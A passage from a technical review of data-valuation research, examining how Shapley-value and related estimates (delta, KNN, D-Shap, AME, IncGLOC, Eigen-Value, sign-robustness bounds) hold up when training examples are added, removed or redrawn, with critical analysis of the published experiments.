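Two shortcuts avoid most of the computation. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) gives a new example the average value of its closest neighbours and leaves the old values unchanged. After a deletion, it divides the lost example's value among the neighbours. KNN+ also adjusts the old values when an example is added. It removes a few training examples in turn, records how the other values change, and fits a curve for each label that relates the change to similarity. It then uses these curves to estimate the adjustments.

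### The accuracy tests

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on a sample of 100 flowers from the Iris dataset, adding or deleting one or two. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest gap it can, and utility was its accuracy on test flowers. Training it again on the same data normally gives the same model, so training adds little run-to-run noise. But the test is coarse, because with 101 of the 150 flowers in training, at most 49 remain for testing. One extra correct answer therefore raises the accuracy by at least 0.02, twice the average data value.

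Computing exact Shapley values was infeasible, so the reference values came from a sample of 1,000 orderings per example, or about 100,000 in all. The sampling methods used 20 orderings per example, or about 2,000 in all. The table gives the mean squared error against the reference values, in millionths.

| Method | One added | Two added | One deleted | Two deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old values kept, newcomers get the average | 2.66 | 3.17 | not tested | not tested |
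| Fresh sampling | 2.48 | 2.17 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| Truncated fresh sampling | 54.7 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Pivot | 0.245 | 1.39 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Delta | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| YN-NN | not applicable | not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| KNN | 1.65 | 2.36 | 1.52 | 4.16 |
| KNN+ | 1.46 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 2.10 |

Keeping the old values after one addition did almost as well as recomputing them, with an error of 2.66 against 2.48. The recomputed values are noisy because they were estimated from only 2,000 orderings, while the old values are precise but were computed without the added example. The old values must have come from a much larger sample, because 2,000 orderings would have produced an error of about 2.5 from noise alone, and KNN, which reuses the old values, has a total error of only 1.65.

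The method in the first row and KNN both leave the 100 old values unchanged and differ only in the value they give the new flower. The whole gap between 2.66 and 1.65 comes from that flower, whose value was off by at least 0.01 in the first row. The old values account for at most 1.65, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.0013 or less. For the existing flowers, keeping the old values was probably more accurate than recomputing them.

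A typical change of 0.0013 is about 13% of an average value of 0.01, so the new flower had a real effect. Spreading the same total over 101 flowers instead of 100 lowers the average by only 0.0001, so most of the change was a redistribution of value among the flowers.

But an auditor limited to 2,000 orderings could easily have missed the change. Sampling error alone would make two independent estimates, one before the addition and one after, differ by about 5 millionths in mean square. The true change would add at most 1.65 millionths, so at least three quarters of the observed mean squared difference would be noise.

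The delta method got much closer, with an error of 0.153. The reference used 50 times as many orderings as fresh sampling, which leaves it with an error of about 0.05, so the delta method was not far from the limit of what this test can measure. Fresh sampling would need at least 16 times as many orderings to match the delta method. But the delta method needs accurate starting values, because any error in them carries over to the new ones.

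The pivot method's error of 0.245 depends on a large stored sample. When both halves used 20 orderings per example, its error was 2.36, about the same as fresh sampling. In a similar comparison with two additions, its error was between 4.9 and 6.5 for every stored sample Zhang and colleagues tried, worse than keeping the old values. YN-NN's errors of zero mean it reproduced the reference exactly, which is possible only if both used the same sampled subsets. They don't show that it found the exact Shapley values.

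KNN+ reduced KNN's error by only 12% after one addition, so the pattern of labels and distance predicted only a small part of that error. After two deletions, KNN's error was more than twice that of fresh sampling.

### From one change to many

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which between 2 and 10 flowers joined or left the sample of 100. They reported only how long each method took to reach a set accuracy. They gave no errors and did not include keeping the old values as a comparison, so the results don't show how much further the values moved. They mention that the pivot method became less effective with each addition, as its stored half lost precision.

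The largest test used 10,000 records from Adult and again added or deleted only one or two. It has no accuracy results because fresh sampling with 100 orderings had not converged. Each ordering took about 210 seconds, so using 20 orderings per example, as for Iris, would have taken more than a year. With the same number of orderings, the delta method took three times as long as fresh sampling.

The effect of one or two changes can't simply be multiplied to predict the effect of many. With ten identical copies, deleting one raises the Shapley value of each remaining copy from 1/10 to 1/9. If each of nine deletions added that same amount, the last copy would have a value of 0.2, but its true value is 1. Each deletion changes the interactions that determine the effect of the next one.

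Even without such compounding, the total shift depends heavily on whether the changes are in the same direction. If one new flower moves a typical value by 0.0013, ten flowers with unrelated effects would move it by about 0.004, because many of the effects would cancel. If all ten move it in the same direction, the shift is 0.013, which is larger than an average value. The pattern in the Iris plot suggests that ten flowers of one species would cause a shift closer to 0.013, and a mixed batch one closer to 0.004.

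Single changes also become a weaker test of stability as datasets grow. For models with smooth, convex losses and a penalty on large parameters, *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the interaction between two examples shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of other examples in the subset. Substituting this estimate into the identity shows that the change in a value after one addition shrinks almost as fast as 1/n², while the values themselves shrink as 1/n. One addition to a million examples would then hardly affect any value, even in relative terms. But adding a tenth of the data means 100,000 such additions, and if they move a value in the same direction, its relative change doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Stability under one insertion in a large dataset is therefore little evidence of stability under a 10% change.

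In *Equitable Data Valuation Meets the Right to Be Forgotten in Model Markets*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested updates after larger deletions. They used models built for easy deletion, in which the training data are split into shards and a separate small model is trained on each. The models vote, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Their version of the Shapley value uses only orderings that keep the members of a shard together.

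In experiments with up to 1,000 data owners, Xia and colleagues removed either one owner or 5% of them. When one owner left, the delta method was the fastest way to get within 10% of the recomputed values on average. When 5% left, errors built up as the method was applied to each departure in turn, and the results were so unstable that Xia and colleagues left some of them out of their plots. A batched version did much better. It measures the utility of random subsets with and without all the departing owners, then compares the average difference for subsets that contain a given remaining owner with the average for those that don't. These experiments compare algorithms, and again don't show how far the old values were from the new ones.

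The journal version of the original work, *Computing Shapley Values for Dynamic Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds more delta algorithms and covers mixtures of additions and deletions. Its abstract reports that the methods are efficient and effective but does not mention larger changes to the dataset. Others have since studied valuation for changing datasets, including Zhou, Wu and colleagues in *Data valuation by fusing global and local statistical information*.

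### D-Shap and long streams of additions

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, which proposes a method called D-Shap. D-Shap keeps a separate value for every pair of a training example and a prediction. It assumes locality, meaning that each prediction depends only on a small support set of training examples. For a decision tree, the support set contains the examples in the same leaf as the case being predicted. For a support vector machine, it contains the examples whose similarity to that case is above a threshold.

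When a new example arrives, D-Shap finds the predictions whose support sets change and updates only those:

1. It computes Shapley values within the new support set, as if no other data existed.
2. It gives a value of zero to any example that the newcomer has pushed out of the set.
3. It leaves every other value as it was.

If the new example joins a support set without displacing any existing member, the same identity as before gives the correction to each old value, with the size of the support set in place of n. The number of new training runs then depends on the size of the support set rather than that of the dataset.

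Step 2 can create jumps that the exact values don't have. If a support set consists of the ten nearest neighbours, adding an example closer than the tenth drops the tenth from the set and changes its value to exactly zero, although it still counts in subsets that lack closer examples.

The error from this assumption depends on the examples outside the support set. *Local Shapley*, by the same four researchers, gives a bound for a fixed dataset: the error in an example's value is at most half the sum of that example's interactions with all the outsiders. As in the identity, the half appears because an outsider comes before the valued example in half of the orderings. In large datasets, the bound can be much larger than the average value. If each of 10,000 outsiders has an interaction of one millionth, the bound is 0.005, while the average value of one example among 10,000 is at most 0.0001.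 *Local Shapley* acknowledges that locality may fail in models whose parameters depend heavily on all the data, and recommends larger support sets there.

These experiments add many more examples than the earlier ones did. They add between 45 and 1,000, one at a time, until the whole reserve is in the training set. Yang and colleagues then compare the updated values with values estimated from a large fresh sample. The table gives the Spearman correlation for D-Shap, for truncated sampling from scratch, and for B-Delta, a method from the 2025 journal article.

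| Model and data | Examples at start | Added | D-Shap | Truncated fresh sampling | B-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours, handwritten digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.753 |
| Decision tree, Iris | 105 | 45 | 0.760 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 398 | 171 | 0.636 | 0.814 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.462 | 0.426 | 0.318 |
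| Graph network, scientific papers | 1,708 | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.822 | 0.643 |

The experiments test accuracy after large additions, including two that doubled the dataset. For nearest neighbours, where locality is most plausible, D-Shap did about as well as truncated sampling and took 59 seconds per addition, compared with more than six hours for the reference method. It did clearly worse for the support vector machine, whose boundary can shift everywhere when one example is added. The comparison leaves out the original delta method from 2023 because it didn't finish within the computing limit.

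The low figures for the convolutional network are hard to interpret. Truncated sampling also agreed poorly with the reference, at 0.426, even though both estimate the same Shapley values. Estimation error and run-to-run noise could explain much of the disagreement, so D-Shap's 0.462 doesn't necessarily mean that the updates failed.

Judging stability again requires a comparison with the old values, which is missing. A correlation of 0.875 after 1,000 additions shows that D-Shap's updated values matched the new reference fairly well, but not how much the values had changed. If the original examples' old values had correlated with the new reference at 0.85, they would have been stable and updating them would have achieved little, whereas a correlation of 0.2 would have made the updates essential.

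The way Yang and colleagues compute the correlation also limits what it can show. They leave out every pair of example and prediction whose reference value is within 0.001 of zero, because they say sampling noise dominates there. That is reasonable for judging an algorithm, but it removes the pairs in which the example is most likely to switch between helpful and harmful. They also pool the remaining pairs into one ranking. An auditor who adds up each example's values over many predictions would get a different ranking, which this test doesn't cover.

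Another experiment with nearest neighbours varied the size of the support set. Increasing it from 5 examples to 50 raised the correlation from 0.859 to 0.898, with no sign of levelling off, but also raised the time per addition from 16 to 203 seconds. Examples outside the smaller sets evidently had some influence on the values.

For the convolutional network, the support set contains the 20 training images closest to the test image in the network's internal representation. Yang and colleagues learn that representation before adding any data and then hold it fixed. A company that doubled its data and retrained the whole network would also change the representation, and therefore which images count as close. D-Shap handles deletions by recomputing the affected support sets in the same way, but the experiments cover only additions.

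## Adding or removing a tenth of the data: the mean and variance test

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information*, tested a much larger change. They computed values for 90% of a dataset, added the other 10%, and computed all the values again. In a second test they started with the whole dataset and removed 10%. Each time they directly compared the old and new values of the examples present both before and after, and concluded that the values changed only slightly.

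The test used two datasets. The electricity dataset has 38,474 training examples in two classes, with six features each. The other dataset is simulated and has two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class, with one cloud twice as spread out as the other. On both datasets, the mean of the data values moved by less than 0.05 and the variance by less than 0.01. The only other results reported are plots of the distributions.

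The figures are for normalised values. In their other histograms, Zhou and colleagues used min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 and preserves the relative spacing of the values between them. They presumably did the same here.

Zhou and colleagues don't state whether the 10% they removed in the second test was the 10% they had added in the first. If it was, both tests compare the same two datasets in opposite directions, and the second contributes little beyond another round of estimation. In May 2026 they published a revised version in the journal *Information Fusion*. Its abstract describes the analysis of value distributions only in general terms and gives no new figures for how far the values moved.

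### The AME regression

The values in these tests are estimates of the average marginal effect (AME), which Lin, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022). They planted poisoned images in CIFAR-10 to make a network misclassify certain test images. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the network's wrong answer, so the leave-one-out value of any single image was close to zero. The training data mattered only in smaller subsets, containing 10% to 50% of the images. Since nobody knows in advance which subset sizes matter, the AME averages over many.

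The AME of example i is its average marginal contribution to random subsets of the other examples. Each subset has its own inclusion probability p, drawn from a chosen distribution. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the AME is the Shapley value.

The estimation works as follows:

1. Draw M subsets, train a model on each, and record its utility.
2. For each subset, give example i the number 1/p if the subset contains it and −1/(1−p) if it doesn't.
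3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the utilities from these numbers, with one coefficient for each example.
4. Multiply each coefficient by v, the average of 1/(p(1−p)), to get the example's value.

The numbers in step 2 average to zero for every p, and those of different examples are uncorrelated. With enough subsets, each coefficient therefore depends only on how utility changes when its own example is included. Multiplying the utilities by an example's numbers and averaging gives the mean utility with the example minus the mean utility without it, which is the example's marginal contribution. As with the Banzhaf estimator, every trained model contributes to the estimate of every value.

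In practice p has to stay away from 0 and 1, because v is infinite if p can come arbitrarily close to either. Zhou and colleagues chose p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in their accuracy tests. The result only approximates the Shapley value, because it leaves out nearly all very small and very large subsets.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues designed the method for cases where only a few examples matter. They used LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, so they could train fewer models than there were examples. In one test, they used about 12,500 subsets and an added filter against false positives to look for 50 poisoned images among 50,000. They found 54% of the poisoned images, and about 97% of the images they flagged were poisoned.

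For the 90/10 test, Zhou and colleagues dropped the penalty and used ordinary least squares. They argued that they no longer needed to assume sparsity because they had set the number of subsets equal to the number of examples.

### Why the mean and variance hardly move

The mean almost has to stay the same, because efficiency fixes it at (U(D) − U(∅))/n for Shapley values. Suppose that training on the electricity data raises accuracy by 0.25, with or without the last tenth. The mean value is then 0.25/34,626, or 0.0000072, before the addition and 0.25/38,474, or 0.0000065, after it, no matter how the values of individual examples change.

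Zhou and colleagues compare only the original 34,626 of the 38,474 examples. But if the added tenth is a random sample, its average value will be close to that of the original examples, whose mean will still be about 0.0000065.

AMEs with a restricted range of p satisfy a constraint similar to efficiency, though not efficiency itself. At any fixed p, the AMEs of all the examples add up to the slope of the learning curve, the rate at which average utility rises as p increases. Their mean is therefore that slope averaged over the chosen values of p and divided by n. This mean also depends on how well the model learns overall, not on how credit is divided among the examples.

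The variance doesn't depend on which example has which value either. If five examples have the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a change to the dataset reverses their order, the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance at 0.08, but the most valuable example becomes the least valuable.

The general relationship is

mean squared change = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

where m₁ and m₂ are the old and new means, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and r is the ordinary correlation between the old and new values. The published figures limit the first two terms and leave the third one free. In the reversed list, the first two terms are zero, r is −1, and the third term is 2 × 0.08 × 2 = 0.32. The typical change is therefore 0.57, on a list whose values span only 0.8.

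Zhou and colleagues had the old and new values of every original example, so they could have calculated r without training more models.

### What normalising does to the figures

Min-max scaling makes the mean and variance even harder to interpret, because the scale depends on only two examples, those with the lowest and highest values. Suppose the raw values run from −0.001 to 0.001 with a mean of 0.0000072. The normalised mean is 0.504. If only the highest value changes, rising to 0.0012, the normalised mean falls to 0.458. Changing the value of one example out of 34,626 therefore shifts the normalised mean by 0.046, almost the whole 0.05.

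Normalisation can also hide changes in the raw values. If every raw value doubled, the normalised values would stay the same, at least if Zhou and colleagues scaled the old and new values separately, which they don't specify. Scaling also doesn't preserve zero, so a normalised value of 0.4 could belong to a helpful example or a harmful one, and the figures can't show whether any example changed sign.

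Most of the values occupy a narrow part of the scale from 0 to 1, so the limits of 0.05 for the mean and 0.01 for the variance are looser than they look. Zhou and colleagues tested the shape of the distribution on two datasets, the simulated one and a set of image features, and found it consistent with a bell curve. If the electricity values have the same shape, the highest and lowest of the 34,626 should be about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, which makes the standard deviation about 0.12 and the variance about 0.014 after scaling. The limits would then allow the variance to fall by about two thirds and the mean to shift by 0.4 standard deviations.

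Two unrelated sets of values would usually pass this test. When two independent sets of 34,626 random numbers from the same bell curve are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, their means typically differ by about 0.03, because their extremes differ, and their variances by about 0.002. Both differences are within the published limits.

### As many subsets as examples

This matters because the values may contain a lot of noise. With as many subsets as examples, the regression has as many coefficients as utilities to match, so it can generally match all of them exactly. The effects of random seeds, and of interactions that a linear formula can't express, then appear as differences between examples instead of as error.

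A standard approximation for regressions with random inputs gives the size of the problem. Let σ be the typical gap between a utility and the best linear fit. The standard error of each value is then about

σ × √(v / (M − n))

which grows without limit as M comes down towards n. If M were twice n, with σ at 0.01 and p chosen from the four probabilities above, the standard error would be about 0.00012. That is 17 times the mean value of 0.0000072. At M = n the approximation breaks down, and the error is usually larger still.

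Zhou and colleagues justify their choice by noting that AME estimates converge to Shapley values as the number of subsets grows. Lin, Zhang and colleagues proved this for a suitable distribution of p, but only in the limit of unlimited subsets, and one subset per example is far from that limit. When they compared ways of estimating Shapley values on handwritten digits, their tests went beyond 50 subsets per example.

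Heavy noise would produce much of what Zhou and colleagues saw. Errors that combine many small independent effects tend to follow a bell curve, and their histogram looks much the same whichever tenth of the data is missing.

The values must have contained some signal, though, because points of the same class in the simulated data had more similar values the closer together they were. Zhou and colleagues could have measured how much of the variation was signal by valuing the same 90% of the data twice with fresh subsets, but they report no such baseline, so the share is unknown.

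Another experiment in their paper gives some indirect reason to doubt that individual AME values are reliable when subsets are scarce. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in five datasets, then tried to find them by sorting the values into two clusters and flagging the lower one. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples found. AME scored between 0.08 and 0.12, while flagging a random tenth would score about 0.1. Shapley values estimated by a different method scored between 0.23 and 0.94. AME used LASSO here, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the 90/10 test.

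The 90/10 test does support the claim that, on two datasets, changing a tenth of the data didn't transform the overall distribution of values. If the addition had concentrated most of the value in a handful of examples, for instance, the other values would have bunched together near the bottom of the scale, and the mean would have moved by far more than 0.05. This gives an auditor some reassurance, but it doesn't show that any particular example kept its value, rank or sign.

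Comparing values example by example is feasible for changes of this size. Yang and colleagues compared D-Shap's updated values with the recomputed ones this way and found ordinary correlations between 0.68 and 0.93. They did not compare the old values with the recomputed ones.

### IncGLOC and DecGLOC

Zhou and colleagues designed two update methods around small changes in value, IncGLOC for additions and DecGLOC for deletions. Neither method trains new models. Both infer the new values from the old ones and the positions of the examples, which takes minutes.

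Let b(i) be the new value of example i and old(i) its previous value. Both methods look for the values that minimise

Σ S(i, j) (b(i) − b(j))² + λ Σ w(i) (b(i) − old(i))²

The first sum, the neighbour penalty, covers each example i and its nearest neighbours j. S(i, j) is the similarity of their features, with a plus sign if they have the same label and a minus sign if they don't. The penalty draws together the values of similar examples in the same class and pushes apart those of neighbours in different classes. The second sum penalises changes from the old values, and λ sets its strength.

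Suppose two examples have the same label, a similarity of 1, no other neighbours, and old values of 0.2 and 0.6. If w is 1 for both and λ is 1, the new values are 0.36 and 0.44. If λ is 500 instead, they are 0.2016 and 0.5984, so the values barely change.

If the labels differ, S is −1 and the first sum falls as the values move apart. With λ at 500, the two values end up very slightly further apart than before. With λ below 4, the first sum falls faster than the penalty rises, so the total keeps falling as the values move apart and has no minimum. This may explain why, when Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1 in their tests with one added example, the mean squared error ranged from about 0.5 on the best dataset to 19 million on the worst.

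New examples have no old values to stay near, so the second sum leaves them out. Their values start from a weighted average of their neighbours' old values. If a new example's neighbours mostly have other labels, its value can still drift without limit, however large λ is.

The weights w(i) cause a different problem. Zhou and colleagues first wrote the second part as a hard limit, under which the value of example i could move by at most

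ε(i) = (larger dataset size / smaller dataset size) × (1 + c(i)) × ε₀

where c(i) is the share of i's nearest neighbours that the dataset change replaced and ε₀ is a constant. This allows more movement after a bigger dataset change, and more for examples whose surroundings have changed. To make the problem easier to solve, they then replaced the limit with the penalty, and set w(i) to ε(i) divided by the average ε.

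The replacement reverses the intended effect, because a larger weight lets a value change less. An example whose neighbours are all new gets twice the weight of one whose neighbours are all the same, although its value is more likely to have changed. The division also cancels ε₀ and the ratio of dataset sizes, so in the published objective the size of the dataset change affects the methods only through the neighbourhoods. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless tuned ε₀ for IncGLOC and set it to 0.1.

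### Accuracy after one or two changes

Zhou and colleagues motivated IncGLOC and DecGLOC with the 10% test, but the errors they tabulated are for adding or deleting one or two examples, as Zhang and colleagues had done in 2023. They compared the two methods with those from the 2023 work, including the delta method, which estimates the change in each value by sampling. The table gives the mean squared errors against reference values, in millionths. MiniBooNE is a particle physics dataset, the CIFAR-10 column uses features extracted from the images, and fried is an artificial benchmark.

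| Change | Method | Electricity | MiniBooNE | CIFAR-10 | Fried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added | IncGLOC | 1.73 | 1.99 | 3.29 | 2.17 |
| One added | Delta | 7.76 | 4.78 | 8.91 | 4.88 |
| Two added | IncGLOC | 0.236 | 2.67 | 3.52 | 2.04 |
| Two added | Delta | 0.967 | 32.4 | 6.77 | 38.7 |
| One deleted | DecGLOC | 95 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| One deleted | Delta | 389 | 35.8 | 27.8 | 12.9 |
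| Two deleted | DecGLOC | 134 | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.01 |
| Two deleted | Delta | 436 | 54.3 | 6.44 | 45.5 |

The new methods had lower error in all 16 comparisons, by factors of about 2 to 23. But a low error here means agreement with noisy reference values. Those values came from AME with as many subsets as training examples, so they are open to the same doubts as the values in the 90/10 test.

Another result suggests that the comparison may also have been uneven. The simplest method that Zhou and colleagues included keeps every old value and gives the new example the average. After one addition, its error was between 16 and 108 times that of IncGLOC. Yet with λ at 500 or more, IncGLOC barely changes the old values either. If both methods had started from the same values, their results would have differed mainly in the value of the new example, and one example among about a thousand can't plausibly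 account for the gap. The two methods therefore most likely started from different old values. If IncGLOC started from AME values and the other methods from values estimated by sampling orderings, IncGLOC had the advantage of using the same estimator as the reference.

The most informative result for stability is how the error depends on λ. These are the errors of IncGLOC after one addition, again in millionths:

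| λ | Electricity | MiniBooNE | CIFAR-10 | Fried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.3 | 179 | 393 | 210 |
| 50 | 17.2 | 37.9 | 16.0 | 42.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 45.8 | 4.39 | 10.2 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 5.31 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.54 | 1.06 | 3.29 | 2.17 |

The method was most accurate when it held the values close to the old ones. The lowest error came at the largest λ tested on three of the four datasets, and at the second largest on electricity. Deletions gave the same pattern, with the lowest error at λ = 1,000 on three datasets and at 500 on MiniBooNE. Zhou and colleagues chose 500 as their general setting, though the IncGLOC errors they published for one addition match the errors at 500 on two datasets and at 1,000 on the other two.

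Raising λ further would eventually leave the old values unchanged. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well IncGLOC's starting values would have done without any updating, so it isn't clear that the neighbour penalty improved them. Adding one example to about 1,000 should hardly alter the exact values, so the success of a large λ in that case doesn't extend to bigger changes.

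## Replacing the other examples: changes in rank and sign

The mean and variance of a set of data values don't show which examples' values changed. Two experiments followed individual examples while the rest of the training set changed. A 2025 experiment replaced a tenth of the data and tracked the examples' ranks, while a 2024 experiment redrew all the other examples and tracked the signs of the values.

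### Redrawing 20 images out of 200

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Eigen-Value*, kept 180 of 200 CIFAR-10 images fixed and redrew the other 20 five times. They valued the images each time and measured how much the rank of each fixed image varied.

Choi and colleagues were testing a term that they add to existing data values. Models often do worse on data that differ from their training data, and the term estimates how each example affects that risk. It uses the covariance matrix of the image features, which records how the features vary together. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the directions in which the data spread out most and least. Choi and colleagues derive a bound on the extra loss, and this bound grows as the largest eigenvalue rises relative to the smallest. An example's eigenvalue term is the change in the bound when that example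 is removed. Calculating it requires neither labels nor retraining.

They added the term to three methods. KNN Shapley uses a formula to compute exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. LAVA needs no model. It values training examples by their similarity to a clean validation set, the held-out examples used to compute values, as Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2025) explain in *SAVA*. Data-OOB trains many models on random resamples of the data and scores each example by how well the models not trained on it predict its label. appliedAI's *Out of bag estimate for data valuation* describes this as an estimate of test error.

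For comparison, they also ran Deviation, a method from *Distributionally robust data valuation* (2024). Deviation values each example by its effect on the worst-case error over many possible validation sets, because buyers and sellers of data may not agree on which set to use.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test of how useful the values are. Choi and colleagues removed the 500 highest-valued images from a set of 1,000, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on corrupted images. Lower accuracy means that the removed images were more important.

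| Method | Standard deviation of rank | Spearman correlation between runs | Accuracy without the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 48.58 | 0.05 | 47.01% |
| Deviation | 34.25 | 0.45 | 46.57% |
| Data-OOB + eigenvalue term | 19.18 | 0.77 | 43.65% |
| KNN Shapley + eigenvalue term | 7.84 | 0.97 | 38.68% |
| LAVA + eigenvalue term | 7.60 | 0.97 | 43.96% |

The first two columns largely measure the same thing. With n fixed images and an average Spearman correlation of ρ between runs, the average variance of an image's rank is

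(n² − 1)/12 × (1 − ρ)

For 180 images and unrelated rankings, this comes to 2,700, close to the 2,583 that Choi and colleagues found for random values. One version of their paper describes a test with 290 fixed images out of 300, but that would give about 7,000, so the figures evidently come from the smaller test. Their Kendall coefficients imply that about 7% of image pairs swapped order between runs for LAVA and KNN Shapley with the added term, 19% for Data-OOB with the term, and 34% for Deviation.

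These results are encouraging for a change of one tenth, but they don't show that the eigenvalue term improved stability, because the table of stability results has no row for KNN Shapley, LAVA or Data-OOB alone. Choi and colleagues also let the term's weight vary up to 1, so it isn't clear how much of each ranking came from the original method.

How they calculated the term is also unclear. The image networks they used normally produce 768 or 2,048 features per image. With only 200 images, that makes the smallest eigenvalue zero, and the formula divides by it. They must have reduced the number of features or adjusted the matrix, but they don't describe how.

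### Separating new data from new seeds

Each of the five runs also used a different random seed. This matters little for KNN Shapley, because neither its formula nor the eigenvalue term involves randomness. Choi and colleagues don't say whether the validation images stayed the same, but if they did, all the changes in KNN Shapley's ranking came from the 20 new images.

Data-OOB differs because it trained 800 models on random resamples, so its ranks could have changed even if the 200 images had stayed the same. The figure of 19.18 therefore reflects both new data and new seeds.

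Five more runs on one unchanged set of 200 images would have separated the effect of the seeds from the effect of the new images. The rank variance for Data-OOB with the added term was 592. If seeds alone produced a variance of 400, for example, the new images would account for roughly the other 192, which is a standard deviation of about 14 places.

Wang and Jia isolated the effect of noise in the utilities more strictly in a small experiment with ten synthetic points. They computed exact values from the true utilities, then again after adding noise. Because they used every subset both times, estimation error could not contribute to the difference between the rankings.

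### Stable scores that carry little information

LAVA with the eigenvalue term had the steadiest ranking, but dropping the half of the data it ranked highest lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points more than dropping a random half. Data-OOB with the term lowered accuracy slightly more, although its ranks changed more than twice as much. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Amazon book reviews, where accuracy was 82.87% after random removal, 81.62% with LAVA and 56.15% with Data-OOB, both using the term.

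In the limiting case, a method gives every example a value of 1, so no value or sign changes when the dataset does. Ranking the examples by file name keeps their relative order fixed, so the Spearman correlation between runs is exactly 1. Neither method provides any information about what the model learned.

The KNN Shapley results may be close to this limit. Choi and colleagues set the number of neighbours, K, to 1,000, so with only 200 training images, every image is always a neighbour. KNN Shapley's utility is the number of neighbours with the right label, divided by K. Each training image therefore adds 1/1,000 for each validation image of its own class and nothing for the others, whichever other training images are present. Its Shapley value is then the share of validation images in its class, divided by 1,000.

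If the stability test used this same setting, KNN Shapley gave the 200 images at most ten different values, one for each class. Replacing other images could not change those values, and only the eigenvalue term could rank images within a class. The same would apply to the usefulness test, which had 1,000 training images. Dropping the top half would then remove about five of the ten classes almost entirely, which lowers accuracy regardless of the individual images' quality.

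In a replication study, *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024) found another stable but weak score, leave-one-out. They computed values 20 times with the training and validation data fixed and a model whose training involved almost no randomness, so the leave-one-out ranking was practically the same every time. But they note that leave-one-out values usually do worse than methods that average many contributions.

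The study mainly examined class-wise Shapley values, which treat an example's effect on its own class separately from its effect on other classes. Their rankings were more stable than Banzhaf rankings on many datasets, but Banzhaf values were better at finding influential examples on eight of the nine datasets. Semmler and de Benito Delgado conclude that rank stability is necessary but not sufficient for good values.

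### Redrawing all the other examples

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) considered a more drastic change in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, keeping one example and replacing all the others with new draws from the same source. They wanted to know whether a helpful example would still have a positive value and a harmful one a negative value.

Their measure starts with Δ(k), the average marginal contribution of example i to subsets of k other examples. In a training set of n examples, k runs from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value of i is the average of Δ(k) over all k, and its leave-one-out value is Δ(n − 1).

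Δ(k) changes when the other examples change. Its mean over all possible draws, τ(k), is the expected marginal contribution at size k, and its variance is δ(k). Wang and colleagues call an example consistently helpful if τ(k) is at least zero at every size, and consistently harmful if τ(k) is below zero at every size.

The robustness measure, β, is the probability that a redrawn dataset gives a consistently helpful example a negative value, or a consistently harmful one a value of zero or more. A smaller β is better. The measure doesn't apply to an example that helps small datasets and harms large ones, because its value has no single correct sign.

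### The two bounds

Wang and colleagues bound β with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. If the variance is σ², the probability of being at least t from the mean is at most σ²/t².

Take a consistently helpful example with a positive mean value μ. For its value to become negative, it must fall more than μ below the mean. Setting t to μ gives

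β ≤ σ²/μ²

For the leave-one-out value, the mean is τ(n−1) and the variance is δ(n−1), so

β(LOO) ≤ δ(n−1) / τ(n−1)²

The Shapley value is an average of n quantities, so its mean is the average of the τ(k). Its variance is harder to calculate because contributions at different sizes are correlated. But the covariance of two quantities is never more than the average of their variances, so the variance of the Shapley value is at most the average of the δ(k). This gives

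β(Shapley) ≤ [(1/n) Σ δ(k)] / [(1/n) Σ τ(k)]²

The argument for harmful examples is the same with the signs reversed.

To compare the two bounds, Wang and colleagues assume that the average variance over all subset sizes is no greater than the variance at the largest size, and that an example's expected contribution doesn't grow as the subset gets larger. Under these assumptions, the Shapley bound has a numerator no larger than the leave-one-out bound's and a denominator no smaller, so it can't exceed the leave-one-out bound.

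This doesn't prove that Shapley values change sign less often, because the true probability can be far below the upper bound. Suppose the training set contains example i and two others, with ten equally likely draws of the other two. Contributions are in arbitrary units.

| Number of draws | Contribution to no others | To one other | To both (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
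| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −6 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19/3 |

The expected contributions are 4, 3 and 2, so they shrink as assumed. The variances are 0, 9 and 9, and their average, 6, is below the final variance, 9. The Shapley bound is 6/3² = 0.67 and the leave-one-out bound is 9/2² = 2.25. Yet the Shapley value has the wrong sign in one draw out of ten, while the leave-one-out value never does. The leave-one-out value's variance comes from one unusually high value, which raises the bound but can't cause a sign change.

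The evidence for the second assumption is also limited. Wang and colleagues checked it on one randomly chosen example, averaging over three subsets at each size up to 300.

### How often the signs changed

To measure sign changes, Wang and colleagues took 50 training examples and placed each in five different training sets. They counted an example as unstable if any of its five values had a different sign from the majority.

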